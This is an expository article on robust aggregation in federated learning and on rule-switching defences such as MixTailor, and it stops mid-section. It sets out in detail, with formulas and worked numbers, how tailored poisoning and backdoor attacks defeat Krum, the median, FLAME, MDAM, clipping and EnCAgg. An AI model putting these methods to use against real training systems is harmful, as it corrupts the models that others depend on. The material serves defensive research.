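# Switching the aggregation rule in federated learning as a defence against tailored poisoning attacks

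## Federated learning and the rules for combining updates

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. The owners, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes from all clients. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists some early users: Google, for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard; the Chinese bank WeBank, for credit risk; and more than ten drug companies, for drug discovery in the joint project MELLODDY.

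The server never sees the data, so it has no direct way to check that a client trained honestly. Researchers have proposed many aggregation rules, or ways of combining the clients' updates, that limit the harm a dishonest client can do. Other researchers have built attacks that defeat particular rules, usually assuming that the attacker knows which rule the server uses. Rule-switching is meant to keep the attacker from knowing this in advance by having the server use different rules in different rounds, chosen either at random or according to a policy.

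### One round of training

Suppose there are $n$ clients. At the start of round $t$ the server sends out the current model, which is a long vector of numbers, $\theta^t$. Each client $i$ trains that model a little further on its own data and arrives at its own version, $\theta_i^t$. It sends back the difference, $g_i^t = \theta_i^t - \theta^t$, and this vector is its update. The server puts the $n$ updates through an aggregation rule, a function that turns them into one vector, and moves the model by the result:

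$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{Agg}(g_1^t, \ldots, g_n^t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The server then broadcasts the new model and the next round begins. Large systems often use only some of their clients in each round. In some papers, the clients send gradients, which point in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so the server subtracts the combined result instead of adding it.

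The obvious aggregation rule is the average. FedAvg, the standard method, came from Google and weights each client's update by the number of training examples the client holds. It works well when every client is honest, but a single dishonest client can break it. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and five equally weighted clients. Four honest clients send 1, 4, 5 and 6, whose average is 4. To make the server compute −10, the fifth sends −66, since (1 + 4 + 5 + 6 − 66)/5 = −10.

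Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server computes any weighted sum of the clients' updates, $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, with non-zero weights, client $n$ can force the result to be any vector $U$ by sending $\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i g_i\right)$. The client needs to know what the others sent to produce $U$ exactly, but it can wreck the model without that knowledge by sending an update with enormous values.

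Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper about generals and false messages. The term covers broken machines as well as malicious clients, but malicious clients are the worst case because they choose their vectors carefully and can work together.

### Five robust rules

A robust aggregation rule keeps the result near the average of the honest updates even when some updates are malicious. Here $f$ is the number of malicious clients the rule is meant to withstand. If the server has only the updates to work from, $f$ must be less than half of $n$, because otherwise the server cannot distinguish the honest clients from the malicious ones.

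Two popular rules handle each coordinate of the model separately, and Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both. For the **coordinate-wise median** the server lines up the $n$ values in a coordinate and takes the middle one. For the **trimmed mean** it throws away the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$[\mathrm{TM}]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j),k}$$

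where $x_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value in coordinate $k$. In the five-number example the median is 4 and the trimmed mean is (1 + 4 + 5)/3, or about 3.3. The −66 has gone, but an honest 6 went with it, so the answer comes out low. Some loss of this kind is the normal price of robustness. It can be a small one: Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean reaches the best possible order of error when all honest clients draw their data from the same source and the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped).

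**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole vectors. For each update the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates that lie nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Krum then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others. With five clients and $f = 1$, each update has two neighbours. Updates 4 and 6 score 5 each, 1 scores 25 and −66 scores 9,389. Update 5 has the lowest score, 1 + 1 = 2, so Krum gives 5.

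The score counts only the nearest neighbours because two malicious clients could beat a score that ran over all the updates. One would send a distant vector to pull the average of the updates towards it. The other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates. Leaving out the distant vectors prevents this attack, and it allowed Blanchard and colleagues to prove a guarantee for $2f + 2 < n$, provided that the honest updates do not scatter too widely.

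Krum is wasteful because it uses one client's update in place of everyone's. According to Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, practitioners clearly prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - g_i \rVert$$

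Squaring the distances in this formula would give the ordinary average. Without the square, every update pulls on the result equally hard, however far away it is, so a malicious client gains little by sending an extreme update. In one dimension the geometric median is just the median, which is 4 in the example. In many dimensions the server has to approximate it by repeatedly taking weighted averages in which distant updates count for less.

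Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, favoured the geometric median partly because of privacy. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result and hides each client's update. Ordinary Krum requires the server to see each update. Pillutla and colleagues approximated the geometric median with a few secure averages, using about three times as much communication as a plain average, but their method relies on clients following the averaging protocol. A server that switches among several of these rules will usually need to see every update, which reduces clients' privacy.

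**Bulyan** addresses a weakness of Krum in models with many parameters. If honest updates differ by about one unit in each of a million coordinates, they lie about a thousand units apart. A malicious update can match an honest one in every coordinate but one, be wrong there by hundreds of units, and still be closer to it than other honest updates are. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) therefore combines two stages. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has selected $n-2f$ updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the $n-4f$ values closest to the median of the selected updates. Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$, so five clients are too few to protect against even one malicious client. Eleven clients can include at most two malicious ones, in which case the server averages three values per coordinate.

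For the same five numbers, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum gave 4, 3.3 and 5 respectively. Rules that treat the same inputs so differently also have different weaknesses, and rule-switching depends on those differences.

### What "robust" means

The usual definition has two parts, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, state together. Let $R$ be the vector that the server computes, $H$ the set of $n-f$ honest clients, and $\bar g$ the average of their updates. The direction condition is

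$$\langle R, \bar g \rangle > 0$$

This inner product is positive when the two vectors form an acute angle, so the model moves at least roughly the way the honest clients would move it. The distance condition is

$$\lVert R - \bar g \rVert^2 \leq \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2$$

The squared error may be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, and the same $\kappa$ must hold for every input and every choice of which clients are honest. In the five-number example, the honest variance is 3.5 and Krum's squared error is 1, well within the bound for that input.

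*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the distance condition in this form, and Bareilles and colleagues describe it as the currently accepted notion. No rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, suppose four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the four zeros are the honest updates, their variance is 0, so the server must return 0. But the 1 could instead be honest and one of the zeros malicious. The honest average is then 1/4 and the honest variance 3/16, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16. That error is a third of the variance, matching the bound of 1/3 for $n=5$ and $f=1$.

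The table gives the constants that researchers have proved, with their values when one client in five is malicious.

| Rule | Proved upper bound on κ | One in five malicious | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.7 | Allouah and colleagues |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.1 | Allouah and colleagues |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.1 | Allouah and colleagues |
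| Krum | $(1+\sqrt{2})^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 7.8 | Bareilles and colleagues |
| Floor for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | Allouah and colleagues |

The values in the table are proven upper bounds, and the true worst case may be much lower. For Krum with five clients, Bareilles and colleagues can only show that it lies between 1 and 7.8. The table is therefore a poor guide to which rule will do best in practice.

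No rule can meet the direction condition for every set of inputs. Suppose the five updates are 3, 0, 0, 0 and −3. If the −3 is malicious, the honest average is 0.75; if the 3 is malicious, it is −0.75. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no single answer has the right sign in both. The condition makes more sense as a test of a particular round. Zhao and colleagues use it this way, counting an attack on a rule as successful if the inner product is zero or negative. The distance condition does guarantee the right direction whenever $\kappa$ times the honest variance is smaller than $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$, but this guarantee is lost when honest clients disagree strongly with one another.

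### Heterogeneous data and the root dataset

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. One hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, and people type in different languages. Such data are heterogeneous, often called "non-iid". Researchers usually imitate them by dividing a standard dataset unevenly, for example by drawing each client's share of every category from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. Heterogeneity causes two problems for robust rules. A malicious update can pass for one from an honest client with unusual data. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the server may also discard honest updates as outliers, which slows or spoils training even when nobody attacks.

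Allouah and colleagues put a number on the damage. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, and let $F$ be their average loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. If the clients send exact gradients and the server uses a rule with constant $\kappa$ for $T$ rounds, the final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla F(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \leq 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F(\theta_0) - F^*)}{T}$$

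Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $F^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The left-hand side is zero at any point where training on honest data alone would settle. More rounds shrink the term containing $T$ but don't change $4\kappa G^2$. A better rule can lower $\kappa$, but some error of order $(f/n)G^2$ remains for any learning algorithm, including one that switches between rules.

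The server can escape some of these limits if it has trustworthy data of its own. In FLTrust, the server's operator collects a small, clean training set by hand, called the root dataset, and the server uses it to compute its own update in every round. The server weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update, gives no weight to updates that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the length of its own. Cao and colleagues found that fewer than 100 root examples could be enough, even with 60% of the clients malicious, as long as the root data did not differ too much from the clients' data. FLTrust's weakness is that it depends on this similarity. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, object that a server can rarely know how its clients' data are distributed,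 and that holding such data may itself violate the privacy that federated learning is supposed to protect.

### What attackers want and what they know

Poisoning attacks corrupt a model through its training. An untargeted attack lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless, while a targeted attack changes only a few chosen predictions. Targeted attacks often plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when the input contains a trigger, such as a small logo in a picture. The two-part definition of robustness is mainly relevant to untargeted attacks. A backdoor may need only a slight shift from the honest average, well within the limit set by the distance condition, and ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal it.

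The harm an attacker can do depends heavily on what it knows. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, separate knowledge of the other clients from knowledge of the aggregation rule. An attacker always knows the data and updates of the clients it controls. With full knowledge, it also knows the data and models of the honest clients. This is rare in practice, but assuming it helps show the worst case. The attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule, but it isn't safe to assume the rule is secret, since a provider might well publish it to win users' trust. An attacker who knows the rule can design a tailored attack, which is a set of malicious updates made to defeat that specific rule.

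When the server switches rules, an attacker may also know the pool (the set of rules the server chooses from), the odds of each rule, and the next draw (the rule the server will use this round). An attacker who knew the next draw could tailor its updates to it every time, and switching would achieve very little. Much of the debate therefore concerns an informed attacker, who sees the honest updates and knows the pool but has to commit to its own updates before learning the draw.

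Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, argue that choosing the rule at random prevents an attacker from being fully informed. Zhao and colleagues reply that an attacker who knows the pool of rules can test its attacks on every rule beforehand and send whichever does the most damage on average. Both can be true. Random choice hides which rule will be used, but the attacker needs to know this only if updates that do serious harm under one rule do much less under the others.

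## How an attack is fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it on their own computer. They can feed in the honest updates, or estimates of them, along with malicious updates, then adjust the malicious ones until the result does as much harm as possible. Much later work on tailored attacks builds on those of Fang and colleagues and of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta in *Fall of Empires* (2019). Both remain standard; *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes them side by side.

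### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $R$ be the vector the server would compute if every client were honest, and $R'$ the vector it computes when clients 1 to $f$ send malicious updates $g'_1, \ldots, g'_f$. Let $s$ be a list of signs, one for each parameter of the model: +1 if $R$ would raise that parameter and −1 if it would lower it. In every round, the attacker in Fang and colleagues' design tries to solve

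$$\max_{g'_1,\ldots,g'_f} \; s^{\top}(R - R') \quad \text{subject to} \quad R' = \mathrm{Agg}(g'_1,\ldots,g'_f,\,g_{f+1},\ldots,g_n)$$

The objective is large when the attack shifts many parameters far against the direction they would otherwise have moved. One round may do little damage, but the deviations add up over hundreds of rounds. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that counts large deviations in any direction. It worked against Krum but did much less harm to the trimmed mean and the median. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues define a tailored attack more strictly, requiring the output to be exactly $-\lambda R$, with $\lambda$ as large as possible.

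The constraint contains the aggregation rule, so each rule needs its own solution. Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so the attacker only has to get one malicious update chosen. Fang and colleagues set that update to $-\lambda s$, which moves every parameter the wrong way by the same amount, and place the other malicious updates very close to it. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum adds up the distances from each update to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the malicious update, 19 of these neighbours are the near-copies, which add almost nothing to the total. The attacker starts from a computed upper limit on $\lambda$, runs Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum picks the malicious update.

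The trimmed mean and the median treat each parameter separately, and the best attack on them is simpler. Every malicious client sends a value below the smallest honest one if the parameter is about to rise, or above the largest if it is about to fall. How far outside the honest range these values lie doesn't affect the result. In the earlier example with honest values 1, 4, 5 and 6, a malicious 0.9 gives a trimmed mean of 3.3 and a median of 4, just as −66 did, and 0.9 could easily have come from an honest client. The attack therefore uses values just outside the honest range, which are hard for a server to detect as outliers.

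An attacker that cannot see the honest updates can estimate them. It first lets the clients it controls train honestly and uses their average to infer the direction of training. It then assumes that honest values rarely lie more than three or four standard deviations from that average. When Fang and colleagues tested this on a neural network trained by 100 clients, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters.

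Their main experiments also used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small neural network trained with Krum misread 11% of the test digits when nobody attacked. The error rose to 75% under an attacker who saw only its own clients' data and to 77% under one who saw everything. Under the same two attackers, the error rose from 6% to 14% and 23% for the trimmed mean, and from 6% to 28% and 32% for the median. Random noise from the same 20 clients had almost no effect on any of the three rules.

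These results are consistent with the proofs behind the rules. The proofs for the trimmed mean and the median, for example, describe how fast the error shrinks as clients and data increase, but leave out constant factors that can make a great difference to a real model.

The same method can serve other goals. Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, kept the rule as a constraint but had the attacker choose a complete target model $\theta^*$ and minimise the squared distance between it and the model the server ends up with. Against Krum, the attack made the shared model classify a 9 as an 8, with a success rate of about 90%. A version with a simplified distance calculation cut the computation by 73% and still had a success rate of 87%.

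### Scaling the honest average

Xie and colleagues found an attack that needs no search at all. Every malicious client sends the same vector, the honest average turned round and multiplied by a number $\varepsilon$:

$$g'_i = -\varepsilon\,\bar g = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-f} \sum_{j \in H} g_j$$

The attack exploits the fact that an update can stay within the allowed distance of the honest average and still point in a different direction. This matters most late in training, when the honest average shrinks towards zero while the random differences between clients remain.

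For the median, a large $\varepsilon$ is the natural choice because it puts all the malicious values on one side of the honest ones. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1, and malicious values of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average. They also proved a general version for the case where honest clients outnumber malicious ones by one. If the honest values in each coordinate have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, an attacker can reverse the expected median once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$, which eventually happens when training goes well.

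Krum discards distant vectors, so an attack on it needs a small $\varepsilon$ instead, which keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. Each malicious update has two identical neighbours at distance zero and scores 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 although the honest average is about 0.22. The corresponding theorem covers only very large systems, with more than 884 honest clients at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but in practice far fewer were enough.

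Xie and colleagues showed this by training an image classifier with 25 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They started the attack after training had made some progress and averaged the results over ten runs. With 11 malicious clients, Krum failed at small $\varepsilon$ and even at $\varepsilon = 1$, but withstood $\varepsilon = 10$. With 12 malicious clients, the median failed at both positive values of $\varepsilon$ they tried, 0.1 and 10.

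Krum had looked safer in earlier tests because Blanchard and colleagues used an attacker who sent the opposite of the honest direction, scaled to a great length, which is the version of the attack Krum handles best. The earlier tests of the median were similarly limited. Yin and colleagues had the malicious clients train on wrongly labelled data, which probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones, so much of the damage cancelled out.

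### A worked example with twelve clients

Applying the same attack to several rules shows how differently they respond to $\varepsilon$. In this example, two of 12 clients are malicious. Each honest update is the sum of a shared mean, with squared length 1, and its own random noise, with a total variance of 50. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the attacker knows the mean exactly, so the malicious update, $-\varepsilon$ times the mean, contains no noise.

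The expected squared distance between two honest updates is 50 + 50 = 100, because both contribute noise. It is $(1+\varepsilon)^2 + 50$ between a malicious update and an honest one. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its 12 − 2 − 2 = 8 nearest neighbours.

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the distance between a malicious and an honest update is 51.2. A malicious update has the other, identical malicious update at distance 0 and seven honest neighbours at 51.2, for a score of about 358. An honest update has two malicious neighbours at 51.2 and six honest ones at 100, for a score of about 702. Krum therefore picks the malicious update, which is near the centre of the honest updates because it has no noise of its own. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the distance grows to 171. The malicious score rises to 7 × 171 = 1,197, while an honest update's eight nearest neighbours are all honest and give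 it a score of 800, so Krum picks an honest update.

For the median, suppose that the mean and the noise are spread evenly over the coordinates, so that the honest mean in each coordinate is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, of a standard deviation. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the two malicious values fall well below the middle of the honest ones, and the median moves down to a point between the fourth and fifth smallest of the ten honest values. If the noise is normally distributed, the median shifts by about 0.25 standard deviations. Since 0.14 − 0.25 = −0.11, the coordinate moves the wrong way. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the malicious values lie just below zero, among the honest ones, and the median still moves the right way, about half as far as the honest mean.

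The table gives the expected movement along the honest direction, with 1 standing for the honest average and negative numbers for a step backwards.

| Rule | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Krum | −0.1 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The attack that defeats Krum hardly affects a server with no defence, and the attack that defeats the median has no effect on Krum. Rule-switching relies on such differences, because an attacker who must choose $\varepsilon$ before learning which rule the server will use may choose a value that fails against that rule.

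But the protection has a gap even in this small example. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the malicious update scores 602 against 772 for an honest one, so Krum still picks it, and the median is also reversed. In a real attack, the average of ten updates would contain some noise, which would narrow the gap by making Krum reject the malicious update once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 2.4. More malicious clients would widen it. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, where almost half the clients were malicious, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ defeated both rules, so switching between them could not have helped. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues found that the median failed on CIFAR-10 at both $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, even with two malicious clients in 12. How much switching helps therefore depends on the number of malicious clients and the learning task, as well as on the rules.

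### What happens when the attacker assumes the wrong rule

Fang and colleagues measured this difference by designing attacks for one rule and sending them to servers using another. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and the attacker saw only those 20 clients' data. The figures are error rates on MNIST for logistic regression, a simple classifier.

| Attack designed for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
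|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

An attacker who prepares for Krum raises the error by three percentage points instead of 56 if the server uses the trimmed mean. An attack prepared for the trimmed mean has no effect on Krum. But it works well against the median, because both rules process each coordinate separately and Fang and colleagues use the same attack for both. The Krum attack also works against Bulyan, which uses Krum in its first stage. A server would therefore gain little by switching between the trimmed mean and the median, or between Krum and Bulyan.

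The same study tested a filter as a repair for the rules. The server measured how much each client's model raised the loss on 100 labelled examples it held, and removed the 20 worst models before aggregating. Under the attack tailored to the trimmed mean, this brought that rule's error back to 12%, the same as without any attack. Under the attack tailored to Krum, Krum's error fell only from 72% to 58%. A stricter filter, which also removed the models that most increased the number of wrong answers, still left Krum's error at 48%.

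### Rules that clip and filter

Later designers tried to close these openings within the rule itself, mostly by shortening long updates (clipping) or by discarding suspicious ones (filtering). Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, attacked four such rules:

- FLAME shortens every update to at most the median length, groups the updates by direction, and averages the largest group.
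- MDAM has each client send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, which smooths out noise. The server then averages the $n-f$ vectors that lie most tightly together.
- FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier rounds and removes clients that keep departing from the prediction.
- Centered clipping shortens every update to a maximum length $\tau$ and averages them all.

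Yang and colleagues observed that a malicious update which passes the test counts in full, so the attacker's task is to find the most harmful update that still passes. For the filtering rules they start from an update $p$ that would plant a backdoor outright and slide it towards the honest average:

$$g' = p + \gamma(\bar g - p)$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the update is entirely malicious, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the honest average. The attacker wants the smallest $\gamma$ that gets the update past the aggregation rule. For MDAM, the malicious vector's distance from every honest vector must not exceed the largest distance between any two honest vectors. For FLAME, the attacker first cuts the update to a permitted length, then applies the same test to angles. The only unknown is $\gamma$, and the "learning" in the paper's title is the search for it, which halves its step each time and takes about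 five tries.

FLAME had withstood an earlier backdoor attack that splits the trigger among several clients. With 10% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, that attack succeeded on 18% of the images containing the trigger. The tailored attack succeeded on 79%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 72%. MDAM was more resistant. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the tailored attack succeeded only 1% of the time with 10% malicious clients, but 99% of the time with 20%. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 67% of the time with 10% malicious clients.

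Knowing the rule made a large difference in some of these tests and none in others. When the attacker did not know that the server used MDAM, the attack's success rate with 20% malicious clients fell from 99% to 61% on Fashion-MNIST but stayed at 81% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues did not manage to tailor an attack to FLDetector, because its use of past rounds is hard to include in the optimisation. They instead used a version that assumes no knowledge of the rule, which succeeded 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients.

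The attack on centered clipping aims to lower overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attacker takes an honest update and pushes every parameter against its sign, as far as it can without making the whole vector longer than $\tau$, so the server doesn't clip it. On CIFAR-10 with $\tau = 10$ and 10% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 66% to 11%, about what random guessing would give. Fang and colleagues' attack lowered it only to 65%.

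A smaller $\tau$ limits the attacker's influence more, and this worked on Fashion-MNIST, the easier dataset. With $\tau = 0.1$, accuracy there fell only from 81% to 79% when 20% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the same setting gave only 12% accuracy with no attacker present, because the model learned almost nothing from such short steps. At $\tau = 1$ the attack did little damage, but accuracy was only 40% even without it. None of the values of $\tau$ that Yang and colleagues tried gave both strong protection and a useful model on CIFAR-10.

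### An attacker who simulates the server

A new rule will usually pass tests against attacks designed for older ones, so a fair test needs an attacker who has studied the new rule. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test for its own rule.

EnCAgg requires the server to have at least two clients it knows are honest. In each round, the server finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and uses them to plot each update as a point on a plane. It groups nearby points, using the distance between two of the trusted clients to decide what counts as near, and keeps the group that contains the trusted clients or lies nearest to them. Honest clients with unusual data may fall just outside this group, so a small neural network adds artificial points around its edge. When the server groups the points a second time, these artificial points can connect the outlying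 honest clients to the group. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the remaining clients' original, full-length updates.

The weak spot is that the server inspects two dimensions but averages all of them. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the honest updates and full knowledge of the rule, and let it run the projection, grouping and filtering itself. The attacker builds its update from three parts:

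$$g' = g_{\text{ref}} + \delta_{\parallel} + \delta_{\perp}, \qquad V_2^{\top}\delta_{\perp} \approx 0$$

Here $g_{\text{ref}}$ is an honest update, and the two columns of $V_2$ span the plane onto which the server projects each update. The part $\delta_{\parallel}$ moves the malicious update's projection in among the honest ones. The harmful part, $\delta_{\perp}$, is perpendicular to the plane, so it doesn't change the projection. The attacker scales the harmful part up or down based on the results of its simulation.

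EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.51% with 10% malicious clients and 94.67% with 60%, while the seven other methods in the comparison fell to between 70% and 76% at 60%. These figures must come from MNIST, the easiest of the paper's three datasets, since EnCAgg reached only 81.57% on CIFAR-10 with no attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a trade-off between doing damage and staying hidden. The geometry supports this, because a large hidden shift shared by many malicious clients becomes one of the directions in which the updates differ most, so it shows up in the server's plot.

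The test is less severe than it sounds. With 10% malicious clients, plain averaging with no defence still reached 95.47% under the same attack, while an older attack in the same paper, designed without EnCAgg in mind, brought it down to 92.48%. Withstanding an attack that does so little damage to an undefended server is little evidence that a defence works. The result at 60% is more impressive, but it depends heavily on the trusted clients, which Krum and the median don't need. The test also covers only one way of exploiting the rule, devised by the people who designed the rule. Centered clipping and FLAME also looked secure until Yang and colleagues built attacks specifically for them.

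## Drawing the rule at random each round

An attacker can study a fixed rule before training begins. MixTailor, which Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, makes this preparation less useful by having the server draw a rule at random in every round. This is the simplest form of rule-switching because the server doesn't look for signs of an attack or try to work out which rule suits the current round.

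### The draw

The server has a pool of $M$ aggregation rules. In each round, it sends the model to the clients. Once all their updates have arrived, it picks one of the $M$ rules uniformly at random and uses it to combine the updates.

Clients must commit to their updates before the server draws the rule. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the server's code and every honest client's data, and they allow different clients to be malicious in different rounds. The attacker lacks only the server's random numbers, so the defence, like cryptography, depends on a source of randomness that no outsider can predict.

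The server must also know an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. It doesn't need a root dataset or a record of what each client sent in earlier rounds. The designer can add any existing rule to the pool, so the main decision is which rules to include.

A server that doesn't know which attack to expect would naturally choose each rule with equal probability. Game theory can give better probabilities, but only with estimates of how much damage each attack would do under each rule. *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (Xie, Pethick, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory this way.

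### When the average step points the right way

If an attack defeats Krum, every round in which the server draws Krum goes wrong. Random choice can't prevent this, but it may ensure that the good rounds outweigh the bad ones, and Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues define robustness accordingly. Clients in MixTailor send gradients, so the main condition is a version of the direction condition that compares the server's average output with the true gradient of the loss, $\nabla F(\theta)$:

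$$\mathbb{E}[R]^{\top}\, \nabla F(\theta) > 0$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the server's draw and the training examples that the clients sample. A second condition limits the average of the second, third and fourth powers of the length of $R$, which excludes rare but enormous steps. Because the main condition applies to the average output, a pool can meet it even when some of its rules would not meet it on their own.

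Proposition 1 in the paper shows how many rules can fail. Suppose an attack defeats $q$ of the $M$ rules, and let $\bar R_i$ be the average output of rule $i$ under the attack. For a defeated rule, the inner product $\bar R_i^{\top} \nabla F$ is negative, but it can't be lower than minus the product of the two vectors' lengths. Let $\lambda$ be the greatest length of $\bar R_i$ for any defeated rule, and let $L$ be the greatest length of the gradient, both taken over all the models that training might pass through. (This $L$ is different from the one in the bound of Allouah and colleagues.) Each defeated rule then contributes at least $-\lambda L$. Let $\beta$ be a positive number such that every surviving rule contributes at least $\beta$. Since each rule has probability $1/M$,

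$$\mathbb{E}[R]^{\top} \nabla F = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bar R_i^{\top} \nabla F \;\geq\; \frac{M-q}{M}\,\beta - \frac{q}{M}\,\lambda L$$

The right-hand side is positive when $(M-q)\beta > q\lambda L$. Dividing by $q\beta$ and rearranging gives the condition in the paper:

$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{\lambda L}{\beta}$$

The fraction $\lambda L/\beta$ is the ratio of the strongest possible backward push to the weakest forward push. If the two are equal, more than half of the rules must survive the attack. If the backward push can be three times as strong, more than three quarters must survive. Zhao and colleagues derive a similar condition for rules drawn with unequal probabilities, using the total probability of the surviving rules instead of their number.

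The worked example with 12 clients shows why $\lambda$ matters. Suppose the pool contains only Krum and the coordinate-wise median. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Krum moves the model by −0.1 along the honest direction and the median moves it by 0.5, so the average step is 0.2. At $\varepsilon = 10$, Krum moves it by 1 and the median by −0.8, so the average step is 0.1. Choosing at random makes progress on average under both attacks, although each attack causes one of the rules to move the model backwards.

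At $\varepsilon = 5$, however, Krum selects the malicious update at its full length and moves the model by −5, while the median moves it by about −0.7. The average step is almost three units backwards. Adding two rules that recover the honest average exactly would still leave the average step at about −0.9, and it would take six such rules to make it positive. The example exaggerates the danger, since it assumes that the malicious update contains no noise, but it shows that counting the defeated rules isn't enough, because a rule that outputs one client's vector unchanged can do more harm in its bad rounds than several other rules can offset.

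The condition is also harder to meet late in training. As the model nears convergence, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and the surviving rules' contributions shrink with it. $\lambda$ and $L$ don't shrink, because they are maxima over all models. A pool may therefore satisfy the condition early in training and fail it later, when the attack in *Fall of Empires* is also most effective. The proof also takes $q$ as given, so it doesn't limit how many rules a single attack can defeat.

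### Sixty-four rules in four families

The pool in the experiments held 64 rules from four families: the coordinate-wise median, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. Each family had 16 versions, which used different ways of measuring length. The ordinary length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The more general $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\lVert x \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |x_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

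and each version used a randomly chosen $p$ between 1 and 16. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the coordinates in which two updates differ most. The Bulyan versions also varied in the rule they used internally, which could be Krum, the geometric median, the median or a plain average.

An attack that defeats Krum with one norm may well defeat it with the others. If it defeats all 16 versions, then $q = 16$ and $M/q$ is only 4. The table shows how the guarantee changes with the number of families an attack defeats.

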